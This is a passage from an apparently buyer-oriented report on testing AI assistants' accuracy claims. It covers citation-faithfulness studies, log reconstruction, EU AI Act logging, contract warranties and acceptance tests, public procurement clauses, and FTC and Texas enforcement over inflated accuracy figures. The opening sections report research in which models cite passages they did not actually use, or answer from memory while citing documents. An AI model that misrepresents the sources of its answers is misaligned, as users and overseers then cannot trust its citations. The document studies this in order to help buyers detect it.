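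On the three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of citations moved in this way, compared with only 2.9% on a set based on other web text. A rate measured on one kind of document is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

They also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents mainly for correct final answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did worse on the web text, at 5.9%. The study could detect only improvements of about 7 points or more, so a smaller one is possible. The agents also had to use passages that the researchers supplied, though they had been trained to search for their own. Still, the result makes sense, because the training did not penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage.

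The 57% and the 14.0% come from the same question set and the same kind of doctored passage, so the difference must have another cause. Part of it arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only the reruns in which the copied phrase reappeared in the answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all of them. The narrower count would raise the 14.0% to roughly 20%. The rest may come from the models. Command R+ decides which documents to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes a version with them, which could encourage loose matching. This is a guess, because neither team ran the other's model.

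Both results also have a less troubling explanation. The doctored passage does contain the words the researchers added, so a model that cites it may just be following its instructions to cite the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied in their cases.

The altered-fact test avoids this problem because the passage contradicts the answer a model would give from memory. Abbas and colleagues ran it on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the cases the researchers could decide, the models answered from memory 1.2% to 15.7% of the time, depending on the model. The rate generally rose with size within one family of models, but the highest rate came from a mid-sized model in a different family. The researchers did not test the much larger models behind most commercial products.

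The researchers asked one model the same questions without any documents. When it could produce the fact from memory, it later ignored the altered passage 13.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% when it could not. An insurer whose policies have never been public should expect a rate closer to 2.9%. A law firm that asks about famous cases should expect more answers from memory, some of them based on law that has since changed.

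Abbas and colleagues tested whether four standard programs that judge if a passage backs a statement could identify answers a model gave from memory, and the results were close to guessing. Citations did not reveal these answers either. In the four models that cited reliably, answers from memory carried a citation 89% to 100% of the time, much like other answers. A vendor's support rate therefore does not show whether its answers are faithful, meaning that the model actually used the sources it cites.

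If 14% of the insurer's supported citations are unfaithful, the number of well-sourced statements falls from 612 to about 526, or 58% of all 900. This estimate is rough because the altered-fact test covers only statements that contain a changeable fact.

### The reconstruction drill

Traceability can also mean that the vendor can show how the system produced an answer it gave months ago. Suppose a customer complains that in March the assistant told her she would pay the first $350 of a claim, when the right amount was $500. The search may have fetched an old policy, or the model may have misread the current one.

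To find out whether the vendor could tell them apart, the insurer picks 20 past answers at random and asks for the full record of each within, say, two working days. During a trial, it can use answers from the first week. Some should date from before the latest product update, since old records are the most likely to have gaps. The vendor should not know beforehand which answers the insurer will choose.

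| What to ask for | What it helps the insurer find out |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the answer came from the version that the insurer tested |
| The vendor's instructions to the model on that day | Whether a change in the instructions caused the error |
| The retrieved passages, as they read on that day | Whether the search or the model was at fault |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What the assistant looked up or changed in other software |
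| Human edits, with names and times | Who altered or approved the answer |

Vendors' records will probably often lack the passages the assistant used. In the invented example, the vendor has complete records for 12 answers. For the other 8, it stored links to the documents instead of the passages, and the insurer has since revised those documents. The vendor can therefore show which policy the assistant consulted but not what the policy said at the time.

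The vendor may offer to run the question again instead of producing the record. This is a poor substitute, because the old model may no longer be available and the same model may answer differently. Even if the vendor produces all 20 records, up to about 14% of its records could still be incomplete, by the same calculation as for a test without errors.

#### What logs can prove

A complete log can show that the $350 policy was among the passages the model received at 10:14 on 3 March, and that nobody edited the answer before the customer saw it. If nobody has altered the log, this is usually enough to assign responsibility and fix the fault.

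Even if the model was given the old policy, the figure may have come from somewhere else. The citation can't show why the model wrote the figure, and neither can the model's own explanation, which is only more generated text.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how a model decides whether to cite a document. They ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal calculations from one run to the other to find which ones controlled whether it cited. The decision depended heavily on shallow clues, such as the same name appearing in both the question and the document. When they strengthened the parts involved by 20%, more than 90% of the missing citations appeared, and the answers hardly changed. This suggests that the model may decide whether to cite separately from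 working out the answer. The evidence comes from one small model, but ordinary logs would not record such a process in any model.

A log of inputs, outputs and model versions would also not show who was supposed to check an answer or whether they did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over that responsibility or from checks that never took place. In the drill, the insurer can ask who was responsible for reviewing each answer and whether they opened it.

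#### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically for as long as they exist. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system after sale and in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

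Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both duties begin with the Act's other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. These postponed dates are now law, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

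The home insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, so these rules would not apply to it. Even a vendor that had to follow them could fail the drill, because Article 12 does not mention retrieved passages or instructions to the model. Six months is also short for an insurer, whose customers may dispute a claim a year or more after the assistant gave its answer.

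## Writing the test into the contract and repeating it

If the contract doesn't mention the trial results, the vendor owes the buyer nothing, even when its product passed every test. The home insurer therefore has to write its tests into the contract and check the vendor's standard terms for clauses that cancel what the advertising promised.

### How standard terms can cancel an advertisement

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertised its Automated Reasoning checks with "up to 99% verification accuracy". A customer who buys them without negotiating accepts the AWS Customer Agreement. Its standard wording has for years included three clauses that matter here:

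- "As is": Amazon supplies its services as they are and does not promise that they will be free of errors.
- Entire agreement: the contract replaces all earlier statements between the two sides on the same subject, whether written or spoken.
- Liability cap: if Amazon is liable, it generally owes no more than the customer paid for that service in the previous 12 months.

Suppose a customer finds that the checks confirm only 15% of its correct answers. Under the first clause, Amazon never promised more, and under the second, the advertisement is not part of the contract. Even if the customer won a claim, the third clause would limit how much Amazon had to pay.

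This is not unusual, and Amazon can reasonably defend it because one agreement covers hundreds of services and the accuracy of these checks depends on the customer's own rules. But the 99% figure is probably not contractually binding.

A buyer may still be able to sue for misrepresentation, since many legal systems don't let a seller use a contract to escape liability for fraud. The outcome varies between countries and American states, and proving that a salesperson lied is much harder than proving that four answers out of 200 were wrong.

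The simplest fix is a warranty, a promise in the contract that entitles the buyer to compensation if it is false. The warranty should contain the restated claim, and the contract should state that it overrides the "as is" and entire-agreement clauses. If a vendor advertises that it eliminates hallucinations but will warrant only "reasonable efforts" to reduce them, the buyer learns how much confidence the vendor has in its claim.

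The US General Services Administration (GSA) buys for federal agencies. Its new AI clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, including those that users accept by clicking a box, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Few private buyers have enough bargaining power to get such a broad clause, but they can ask that the warranty and the test override conflicting vendor terms.

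### The definition of error and the acceptance test

The insurer needs two schedules, which are attachments that form part of the contract. One defines what counts as an error, and the other sets out the acceptance test that the product must pass before the insurer is bound to take it.

The first schedule contains the grading rules, including how graders treat unsupported statements, hedges and refusals, with examples such as the burst-pipe answer. It also names an outside expert to settle disputes, because the vendor will probably contest any error that makes its product fail the test.

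The second schedule fixes the version and settings, the number of questions, how the insurer will draw them, and the pass mark. For the 200 everyday questions, the pass mark is at most three errors and 20 refusals. The schedule should leave out the questions, which have to stay secret. The insurer can give a lawyer a sealed copy of the questions before the test to show that it didn't pick harder ones later.

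The schedule also has to limit the number of attempts. A product with a 2% error rate has a 43% chance of passing this test on a single try, but an 81% chance of passing at least once in three tries. A fair limit is one retest, on new questions, after the vendor has explained what it fixed.

The contract should define failure as a number of errors in a sample of a stated size. If it says "no more than three errors in 200 answers", the two sides can dispute only the grading. If it says "the error rate will not exceed 2%" and the insurer finds five errors in 100 answers, the vendor could reply that a product with a true error rate of exactly 2% would make at least that many errors about 5% of the time.

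### Remedies short of termination

Ending the contract is a weak threat if the insurer has already retrained its staff and connected the assistant to its website. It needs smaller remedies that it would really use, in rising order:

1. The vendor explains each error and fixes the cause within ten working days. If a new version caused the problem, the vendor restores the old one.
2. Until then, the insurer can switch the assistant off for the affected subjects and pay less.
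3. The vendor credits 10% of that month's fee and pays for the extra grading.
4. If the product fails again within three months, the insurer can leave without a penalty and take its data and logs.

Credits rarely cover the loss. Suppose the assistant costs $10,000 and answers 5,000 questions a month, and its error rate rises from 1% to 5%. The insurer gets 200 more wrong answers a month. If each costs it $50, it loses $10,000 and receives a $1,000 credit. The right to switch the assistant off quickly is therefore worth more than the credit.

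Federal agencies have a strong form of this right. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with the problem. Vendors won a limit on their liability for the cost of removing a system when the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failure. The limit is 25% of the order, or $50,000 on a $200,000 order.

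### When the vendor changes the model

A warranty based on tests of one model may mean little after the vendor switches to another. The contract should therefore require notice of any change to the model, the vendor's instructions to it, its search settings or its effort level. It should also give the insurer time to test the new version while the old one is still running.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contains a useful model for repeating the test. It required vendors to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to both the old and new versions for at least 30 calendar days before a major change and 15 before a minor one. The June draft kept those periods, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

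*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) advises private buyers to combine notice of a change, access to the new model and their own tests, as the final clause does. With notice alone, a buyer knows when a model will disappear but not whether its replacement is any good.

The number of days matters because the insurer's 300-question test takes 100 hours to grade. Thirty calendar days contain about 22 working days, or 176 hours for one full-time person, which is enough. Fifteen days contain about 11 working days, or 88 hours, so the insurer would need a second person or a smaller test. If two people grade every answer, the insurer needs two graders even with thirty days.

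Some changes are missed because nobody planned them as changes. The final GSA clause also requires vendors to report, within seven calendar days, any material change that makes the model's answers materially less truthful. The government may therefore learn of such a change only after the new version is live. The insurer's assistant would answer about 1,200 questions in seven days.

Many vendors build on other companies' models and can't control when those models are retired. They can still promise to pass on any retirement notice within two working days and to keep offering the old model for as long as their supplier does.

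### Logs and the right to test

The contract should require the vendor to produce every record needed for the reconstruction drill. It should also specify how quickly the vendor must produce the records and how long it must keep them.

A ban on testing can prevent these checks. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent. People in the database industry call these DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. In 2003 a New York court found that the antivirus company Network Associates had used a deceptive clause of this kind, but the decision depended on the clause's wording and did not outlaw such clauses in general.

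Other restrictions can stop a test without mentioning testing. A ban on automated queries, which vendors usually include to prevent copying, would stop the insurer from using a script to send its 300 questions. A broad confidentiality clause might prevent the insurer from showing the results to its auditor.

AWS's standard service terms take a milder approach. Customers may test its services and publish the results if they let Amazon test their products in return and disclose enough for others to repeat the test. These conditions are reasonable because a badly designed test can unfairly damage a vendor. The insurer could similarly give the vendor two weeks to comment before publishing anything.

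### What public buyers require

Governments buy enough software to insist on terms that most companies can't get. Their rules differ on whether the vendor must show that the product works or only hand over documents about it.

#### United States

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets the strictest requirement for evidence. Agencies must test proposed systems before purchase as far as practicable, and their contracts must let them keep testing afterwards, for example every quarter. The memo applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from about October 2025, and exempts common products that include some AI, such as word processors.

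When agencies run their own evaluations, they must use data that resembles real use, and the vendor should not be able to see that data. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then watch closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to check or, if practicable, repeat. The contract must not stop the agency from sharing the results internally, but the memo does not give the agency a right to publish them.

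The memo also encourages agencies to require vendors either to meet a performance standard before releasing a new version or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. It sets no error rate, so each agency has to choose its own.

GSA's clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, relies more on the government to take the initiative. It covers chatbots, agents and productivity tools that handle government data and have a language model as a material feature. Vendors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and indicate uncertainty, so a vendor could comply and still supply a product that is often wrong.

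The government balances this with a right to run its own automated assessments, including tests of truthfulness. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that under the June draft it could run them unannounced and with benchmarks it never discloses. How demanding the clause is therefore depends on the tests that agencies run.

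#### European Union

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template that public bodies can attach to their contracts. The Commission calls it a working document, and its use is voluntary. Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* recommends it to private companies as a reference.

Under the template, the supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. It must run the test in the buyer's own environment if asked, and hand over the documentation. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and can publish the conclusions. If the supplier doesn't fix the defects by the buyer's deadline, it is in default. The buyer pays the auditor, and it also pays the supplier's costs unless the audit finds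 a breach.

The definition of a system's "intended purpose" includes the use described in promotional materials and sales statements, and the supplier's thresholds have to suit that purpose. A vendor that advertised its assistant for legal deadlines would find it hard to argue later that the tool was only for drafting emails. But the definition covers only what the product is for, so an advertised accuracy of 99% would still not become a warranty.

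The template also has gaps:

- The annex for the required level of accuracy is blank, with an instruction to describe it there. A buyer who skips that page gets only a duty of "appropriate" accuracy.
- The supplier compensates the buyer for outside claims about intellectual property, data protection and privacy, but the template has no similar promise for wrong answers.
- Real-time access to the logs is optional, although the supplier must keep the logs under its control during the contract and deliver them at the end.
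- A change that the supplier planned for in its original assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so a vendor that planned regular model updates might avoid a new audit.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement law, criticises the accuracy article in particular and says the 2025 revision left it almost unchanged. The criticism is fair, since the accuracy figure is the hardest part to negotiate and buyers get no help with it. But the clauses on preset thresholds, audits and publication are worth copying.

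The lighter version of the template, for AI that is not high-risk, would suit the insurer's assistant better. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, that version drops the quality-management system, the conformity assessment before delivery and the public register. A buyer who uses it should add an acceptance test.

#### United Kingdom

British guidance focuses mainly on gathering information. The government's 2020 guidelines on buying AI advise departments to describe their problem instead of a preferred product, avoid systems that nobody can explain, and plan for the system's whole life. A later procurement note provides questions for bidders on whether they used AI to write the bid or will use it to deliver the service. Neither document sets a performance threshold.

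| Rules | Evidence that the product works | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memo | Required: the agency tests on hidden data, or checks the vendor's tests | The agency decides |
| GSA clause | Optional: the government may test at any time | None, only reasonable efforts |
| EU high-risk template | Required: the supplier tests against preset thresholds, and the buyer may audit | The buyer fills in a blank |
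| UK guidance | Mostly answers and documents from bidders | None |

None of these texts gives a default error rate for a chatbot, so a private buyer can use the procedure but has to set its own rate.

### A monthly check

An acceptance test covers one version on one date. To find out whether the product stays as good, the insurer could draw 100 real answers at random each month, grade them, and raise an alarm if three or more are wrong. At 20 minutes per answer, grading would take about 33 hours a month.

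If the true error rate stays at 1%, the rule will give a false alarm in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the rule catches it in about 88% of months, and the chance of missing it two months in a row is just over 1%.

The table shows the effect of moving the insurer's threshold. The first column of percentages gives the false alarm rate, assuming the insurer accepts a 1% error rate.

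| Errors in 100 answers that trigger an alarm | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 60% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 14% | 74% |

With a threshold of two errors, the insurer would investigate a healthy product three times a year, and its staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. With a threshold of four, it would miss a fivefold rise in errors about a quarter of the time. Three is a sensible compromise for a product that answers routine questions. If a single mistake could make a customer lose their cover, two might be worth the extra investigations.

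Grading more answers improves both figures. With 200 answers and an alarm at five errors, false alarms fall to about 5% of months, and the rule detects a 5% error rate about 97% of the time. But the insurer then spends 67 hours a month on grading, which may be more than the assistant saves.

The monthly rule detects small declines slowly. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the alarm takes about three months on average to go off. The insurer can also add up the year's results without further testing. In 1,200 answers, a product with a 1% error rate would make about 12 errors, and one with a 2% rate about 24. An alarm set at 19 errors would go off by chance in about 4% of years if the rate stayed at 1%, and would catch a product that had been at 2% all year about 87% of the time.

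A healthy product will trigger some alarms, so a single alarm should not count as a breach. The contract could instead require grading 200 fresh answers after an alarm, and count a breach only if five or more are wrong. A vendor whose true error rate stays at 1% would then have about a 0.4% chance of a wrongful penalty each month, or 5% over a year. A product with a 5% error rate would still be found in breach in about 86% of months.

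The insurer should grade some answers every week instead of grading them all at the end of the month. If it finds the third error in the second week, it can act then. It should also keep counting refusals.

### What insurance and performance warranties show

A vendor may offer insurance as proof of quality. Limebear writes that AIUC-1 certification made "first-of-its-kind" insurance available for the agents that ElevenLabs's customers deploy, but does not say how much the policy pays, what triggers a payment or what it excludes. Without those details, a buyer can conclude only that some underwriter accepted the risk at some price.

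Other insurers have tied cover more closely to measured performance. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has backed the performance guarantees of AI vendors since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI product does much worse than in its initial assessment. One example given at the time was a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

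A policy of that type covers deterioration, so it would not help with a product that was 85% accurate from the start. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 92% might be too small to trigger a payment, although errors would have risen by more than half, from 5% to 8%.

Ordinary business insurance may not fill the gap. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a buyer should check whether its own liability policy contains one. techUK reports that insurers now consider assurance evidence when they decide on cover, so the test results can also be used when applying for insurance.

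The buyer should read the policy itself and look for four things:

- Whom it pays. Many policies protect the vendor against lawsuits, so the customer has to win a claim first.
- What triggers it. A wrong refund promise may count only if a court holds the company to it.
- The limit, and whether customers share it. If a faulty update harms 200 customers at once, a shared limit of $1 million gives each of them $5,000.
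- The exclusions, especially for model changes, known faults and answers that nobody reviewed.

A buyer can learn more from a performance warranty, because the vendor pays more when the product is wrong more often. Printing "hallucination-free" on a brochure costs the same whatever the error rate. Suppose a vendor charges $120,000 a year, its assistant gives 60,000 answers in that time, and the vendor promises $20 for every wrong one. It would pay $12,000 at a 1% error rate, but $60,000 at a 5% rate, which is half its revenue from the contract.

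This works only if someone counts the errors. The insurer grades 1,200 answers a year, so it would find about 12 errors in the better product and 60 in the worse one. At $20 each, the vendors would pay $240 and $1,200, too little to matter to either. The contract should therefore calculate the penalty by applying the sample's error rate to all 60,000 answers.

A cap can also remove the difference in cost between the two vendors. If the vendor limits its payments to 10% of the annual fee, or $12,000, the worse vendor would pay no more than the better one and could make the same promise. With a cap of 50%, the worse vendor would still pay more.

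A refusal is weaker evidence, since a small company with a good product may not be able to risk half its revenue on a single customer. The insurer can instead ask what the vendor would charge for the warranty. If the vendor wants an extra $12,000 a year, it probably expects an error rate of 1% or less. If it wants $60,000, it either expects a rate closer to 5% or doesn't know its rate well enough to charge less.

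## What regulators do about false claims for AI

A vendor that offers no warranty must still obey advertising law. In the United States, a company must have evidence for a factual claim about its product before publishing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule most often and has brought more than a dozen cases about AI products since 2024.

### What makes a claim illegal

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, it asks three questions to decide whether an advertisement is deceptive:

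1. What does the advertisement claim, directly or by implication? The overall impression matters, so small print rarely rescues a misleading headline.
2. Is the claim, or something the company left out, likely to mislead a customer who is acting reasonably?
3. Is it material, meaning likely to affect the decision to buy?

The FTC does not have to prove that an advertisement fooled anyone, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in a comment to the agency.

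The FTC usually judges a factual claim by its substantiation, the evidence that an advertiser must hold before making the claim. A vendor that advertises 99% accuracy in March and runs its first test in June has broken the rule, even if the test result is 99%. A company that says "tests show" must have those tests. For other claims, the FTC weighs how much harm a false claim would do, how much the evidence would cost to produce, and what experts in the field would expect. A claim about summaries of patient records therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim about meeting notes.

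The rule usually doesn't cover vague praise, because reasonable buyers don't take a word like "trustworthy" as a statement of fact, but it can cover more specific terms. Thomson Reuters has listed what it means by "fiduciary-grade", and the FTC could probably treat each item as a factual claim.

The rule covers sales to businesses because the Act refers to commerce in general. The FTC's AI cases have involved schools, the websites of restaurants and shops, and marketing departments. When an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would read it. A law firm might be expected to know that AI makes mistakes, but it cannot know that a vendor counted errors per sentence.

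Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a cheated buyer can't sue under it. Many states have similar laws that let customers sue, though some leave out large companies. Texas, for example, excludes business customers with assets of $25 million or more. Competitors can sue over false advertising under a federal law, the Lanham Act.

FTC actions usually have modest results. According to Fair's (2019) outline of advertising law, the basic administrative remedy is the cease-and-desist order. Most companies settle without admitting anything, so few of these cases lead to a ruling on the facts.

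### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. It marketed the tool mainly to advertisers, marketers and students, and from September 2023 to August 2024 offered unlimited use for $49 a month. Workado claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others, and that the company had trained it on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

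According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado took its 98.3% figure from tests of the model behind its tool, which it had not built. Students in Norway made the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published the results of testing it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, none of which was in the training data. Workado used the academic results and ran no tests of its own, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing.

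| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy that Workado advertised | 98.3% |
| Students' best accuracy on non-academic text, some by people and some by AI | 74.5% |
| Share of non-academic AI text that the model caught | 53.2% |

The FTC confused the last two rows in its own publicity. When it announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general content, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts that it caught. If the test behind both rows had equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model also correctly identified about 96% of the human ones.

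If an editor checked 1,000 articles, 200 of them written by AI, the tool would at those rates catch about 106 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 34 of the 800 written by people. Flagging articles by coin toss would catch about 100 and wrongly flag about 400. The tool was much better than a coin toss, but the advertisement was still badly wrong. The advertised accuracy of 98.3% means about one mistake in 60 texts, while 74.5% means about one in four.

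The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final on 21 August 2025, lets Workado make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must produce the evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Workado must have this evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim, so an old test may no longer be enough after the product changes.

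The order also lists the records Workado must keep about any test it relies on. A buyer could ask any vendor for the same things:

- The test plan, any changes to it, and the reasons for the chosen measures.
- The test data, where they came from, and how many items of each kind they contain.
- The steps the company took to keep training data out of the test.
- The reasons why the test data suit the ways customers will use the product.
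- The statistical analysis, including counts of each kind of right and wrong answer.

Workado must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on one of its claims until five years after it last makes that claim. It had to email its subscribers a notice that included the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. Workado paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

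Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool for independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that a company's evidence can include independent tests but that the order already dealt with the problem.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) stated that Workado would have to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, which might have helped buyers. The order as issued does not require this, although one of its definitions still refers to a "Public Statement" provision. The FTC told both groups that it had made no changes, so the analysis probably described an earlier draft.

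A buyer can easily repeat Workado's mistake by copying its supplier's accuracy figure into its own brochure, which makes the buyer an advertiser too. If the home insurer told its customers that its new assistant was 99% accurate, it would need evidence about that assistant and its own policies.

### Other cases about what a product can do

The FTC has brought several similar cases, nearly all of which ended in settlements. The third column of the table below gives the FTC's allegation in each case.

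| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | It never tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
| Evolv | Its AI scanners found weapons at school doors and ignored harmless items | The scanners missed some weapons and stopped pupils over ordinary belongings | No payment; some schools could cancel their contracts |
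| accessiBe | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards for disabled people | The tool did not do so | $1 million |
| Cox Media Group | Its "Active Listening" service used AI to target advertisements from conversations near people's devices | The service did not listen to conversations | Less than $1 million, shared with two partners |

DoNotPay's robot lawyer is the closest to the legal products that the Stanford researchers tested. The FTC did not need to measure how often it was wrong, because the company had compared it with human lawyers without testing the comparison.

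Evolv's settlement with the FTC let schools cancel contracts they had signed during a period of about 15 months. According to the FTC, one of the company's scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. A school that had found the scanners unreliable could now leave a contract with years of payments remaining, which is more useful to many buyers than a fine against the company or a small refund.

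### Why earnings promises bring the largest judgments

The FTC's biggest AI judgments are against companies that promised customers an income. Growth Cave sold courses and an online business that was supposed to run almost automatically using AI software. The FTC alleged that few buyers earned close to the advertised amounts. Air AI sold small businesses a conversational AI that was supposed to replace sales staff, along with coaching and the right to resell the product. The FTC sued it in August 2025, alleging that it made false promises about earnings and refunds and that some customers lost as much as $250,000.

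Both cases ended in 2026 with judgments in the tens of millions of dollars and bans on selling business opportunities, but the settlements suspended most of the money because the defendants couldn't pay. A suspended judgment becomes due only if a defendant is found to have lied about its finances, so customers are unlikely to receive the full amount.

The law on remedies explains much of the difference from Workado. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could no longer use its main route to court to recover customers' money. It can still recover money from companies that break certain rules, such as those on business opportunities and telemarketing. Sellers of get-rich schemes often break those rules, but a vendor that overstates its product's accuracy usually doesn't. A vendor might therefore pay nothing for a first false accuracy claim, however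 many customers relied on it.

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

A state brought the case most closely related to hallucination rates. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records for doctors, nurses and case managers. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000. It said that it guaranteed its low rate by contract and was on track to get below one severe error per million summaries. The company later advertised a rate of less than one per 100,000, a hundred times lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it also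 claimed a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001%, which is also one per 100,000.

By September 2024 Pieces had written more than 5.4 million summaries. Up to 5,400 of them would contain a severe error at a rate of one in 1,000, but no more than 54 would at one in 100,000. A hospital that had seen both rates would have wanted to know whether the product had improved a hundredfold or the company had changed what it counted. It could hardly have checked the lower rate itself, because it would have had to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

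Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. His office said its investigation had found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The phrase "likely inaccurate" appears in the announcement but not in the agreement the company signed. The announcement did not include the state's own estimate of the error rate or describe any test of the software.

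Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it stated its hallucination rate accurately, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. It objected that the agreement did not mention safety. It also said the industry had no shared system for classifying the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, so Pieces had developed its own.

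The company is right that there is no shared definition, but that also weakens its advertisement. A hospital that read "less than one per 100,000" could not know which errors Pieces counted as severe. If a summary left out a patient's penicillin allergy, one reviewer might call the error severe, while another might not count it as a hallucination because the summary stated nothing false. Depending on which rule it used, the company could honestly report rates that differed many times over.

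The settlement deals directly with this problem. Pieces paid nothing, but for five years it has to do the following:

- When it advertises a metric or benchmark, it must clearly state what the metric means and how it calculated the figure.
- It must not misrepresent how accurate its products are.
- It must tell customers what kinds of data and models it used to train its products, and what the products are for.
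- It must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks to patients and staff, and about misuses that make errors more likely.

The agreement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise to the state that avoids a lawsuit. The state can end it early, after one year, if the company asks.

None of these duties sets a maximum error rate or requires an outside test, but meeting them would have answered several of the questions a buyer should ask any vendor. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) suggests that customers can use the settlement's terms as questions for vetting other AI suppliers.

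The case did Pieces little visible commercial harm. About a week before the settlement, Pieces had announced $25 million in new funding, with two hospital systems among the main investors. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution* reported that the company was sold in September 2025. By then its software had produced more than 10 million documents.

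### A change of course at the FTC

The FTC has become more cautious about regulating AI under President Trump, but it still pursues false claims. Its clearest reversal concerned Rytr, a writing tool with a feature that generated customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature let users produce detailed fake reviews with hardly any input, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering it. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

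The FTC's decision to drop its Rytr order is weak evidence that it has stopped pursuing vendors for false claims about AI. It had accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive, not of lying about its own product. Under the same chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC made its Workado order final four months before dropping the Rytr order, and it settled with Growth Cave, Air AI and Cox Media Group afterward.

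In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems, which follows from an executive order that Trump signed in December 2025. It is mainly about companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that AI companies lead customers to expect their systems to try to answer accurately and objectively. The FTC may therefore treat it as deception if a company deliberately designs its system to pursue some other goal, such as an ideological one, without telling customers.

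The FTC extends this reasoning to changes that a company makes to comply with state law. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems. A vendor that adjusted its hiring software's scores to avoid this liability, without telling employers, could be breaking federal law. The FTC also suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such changes.

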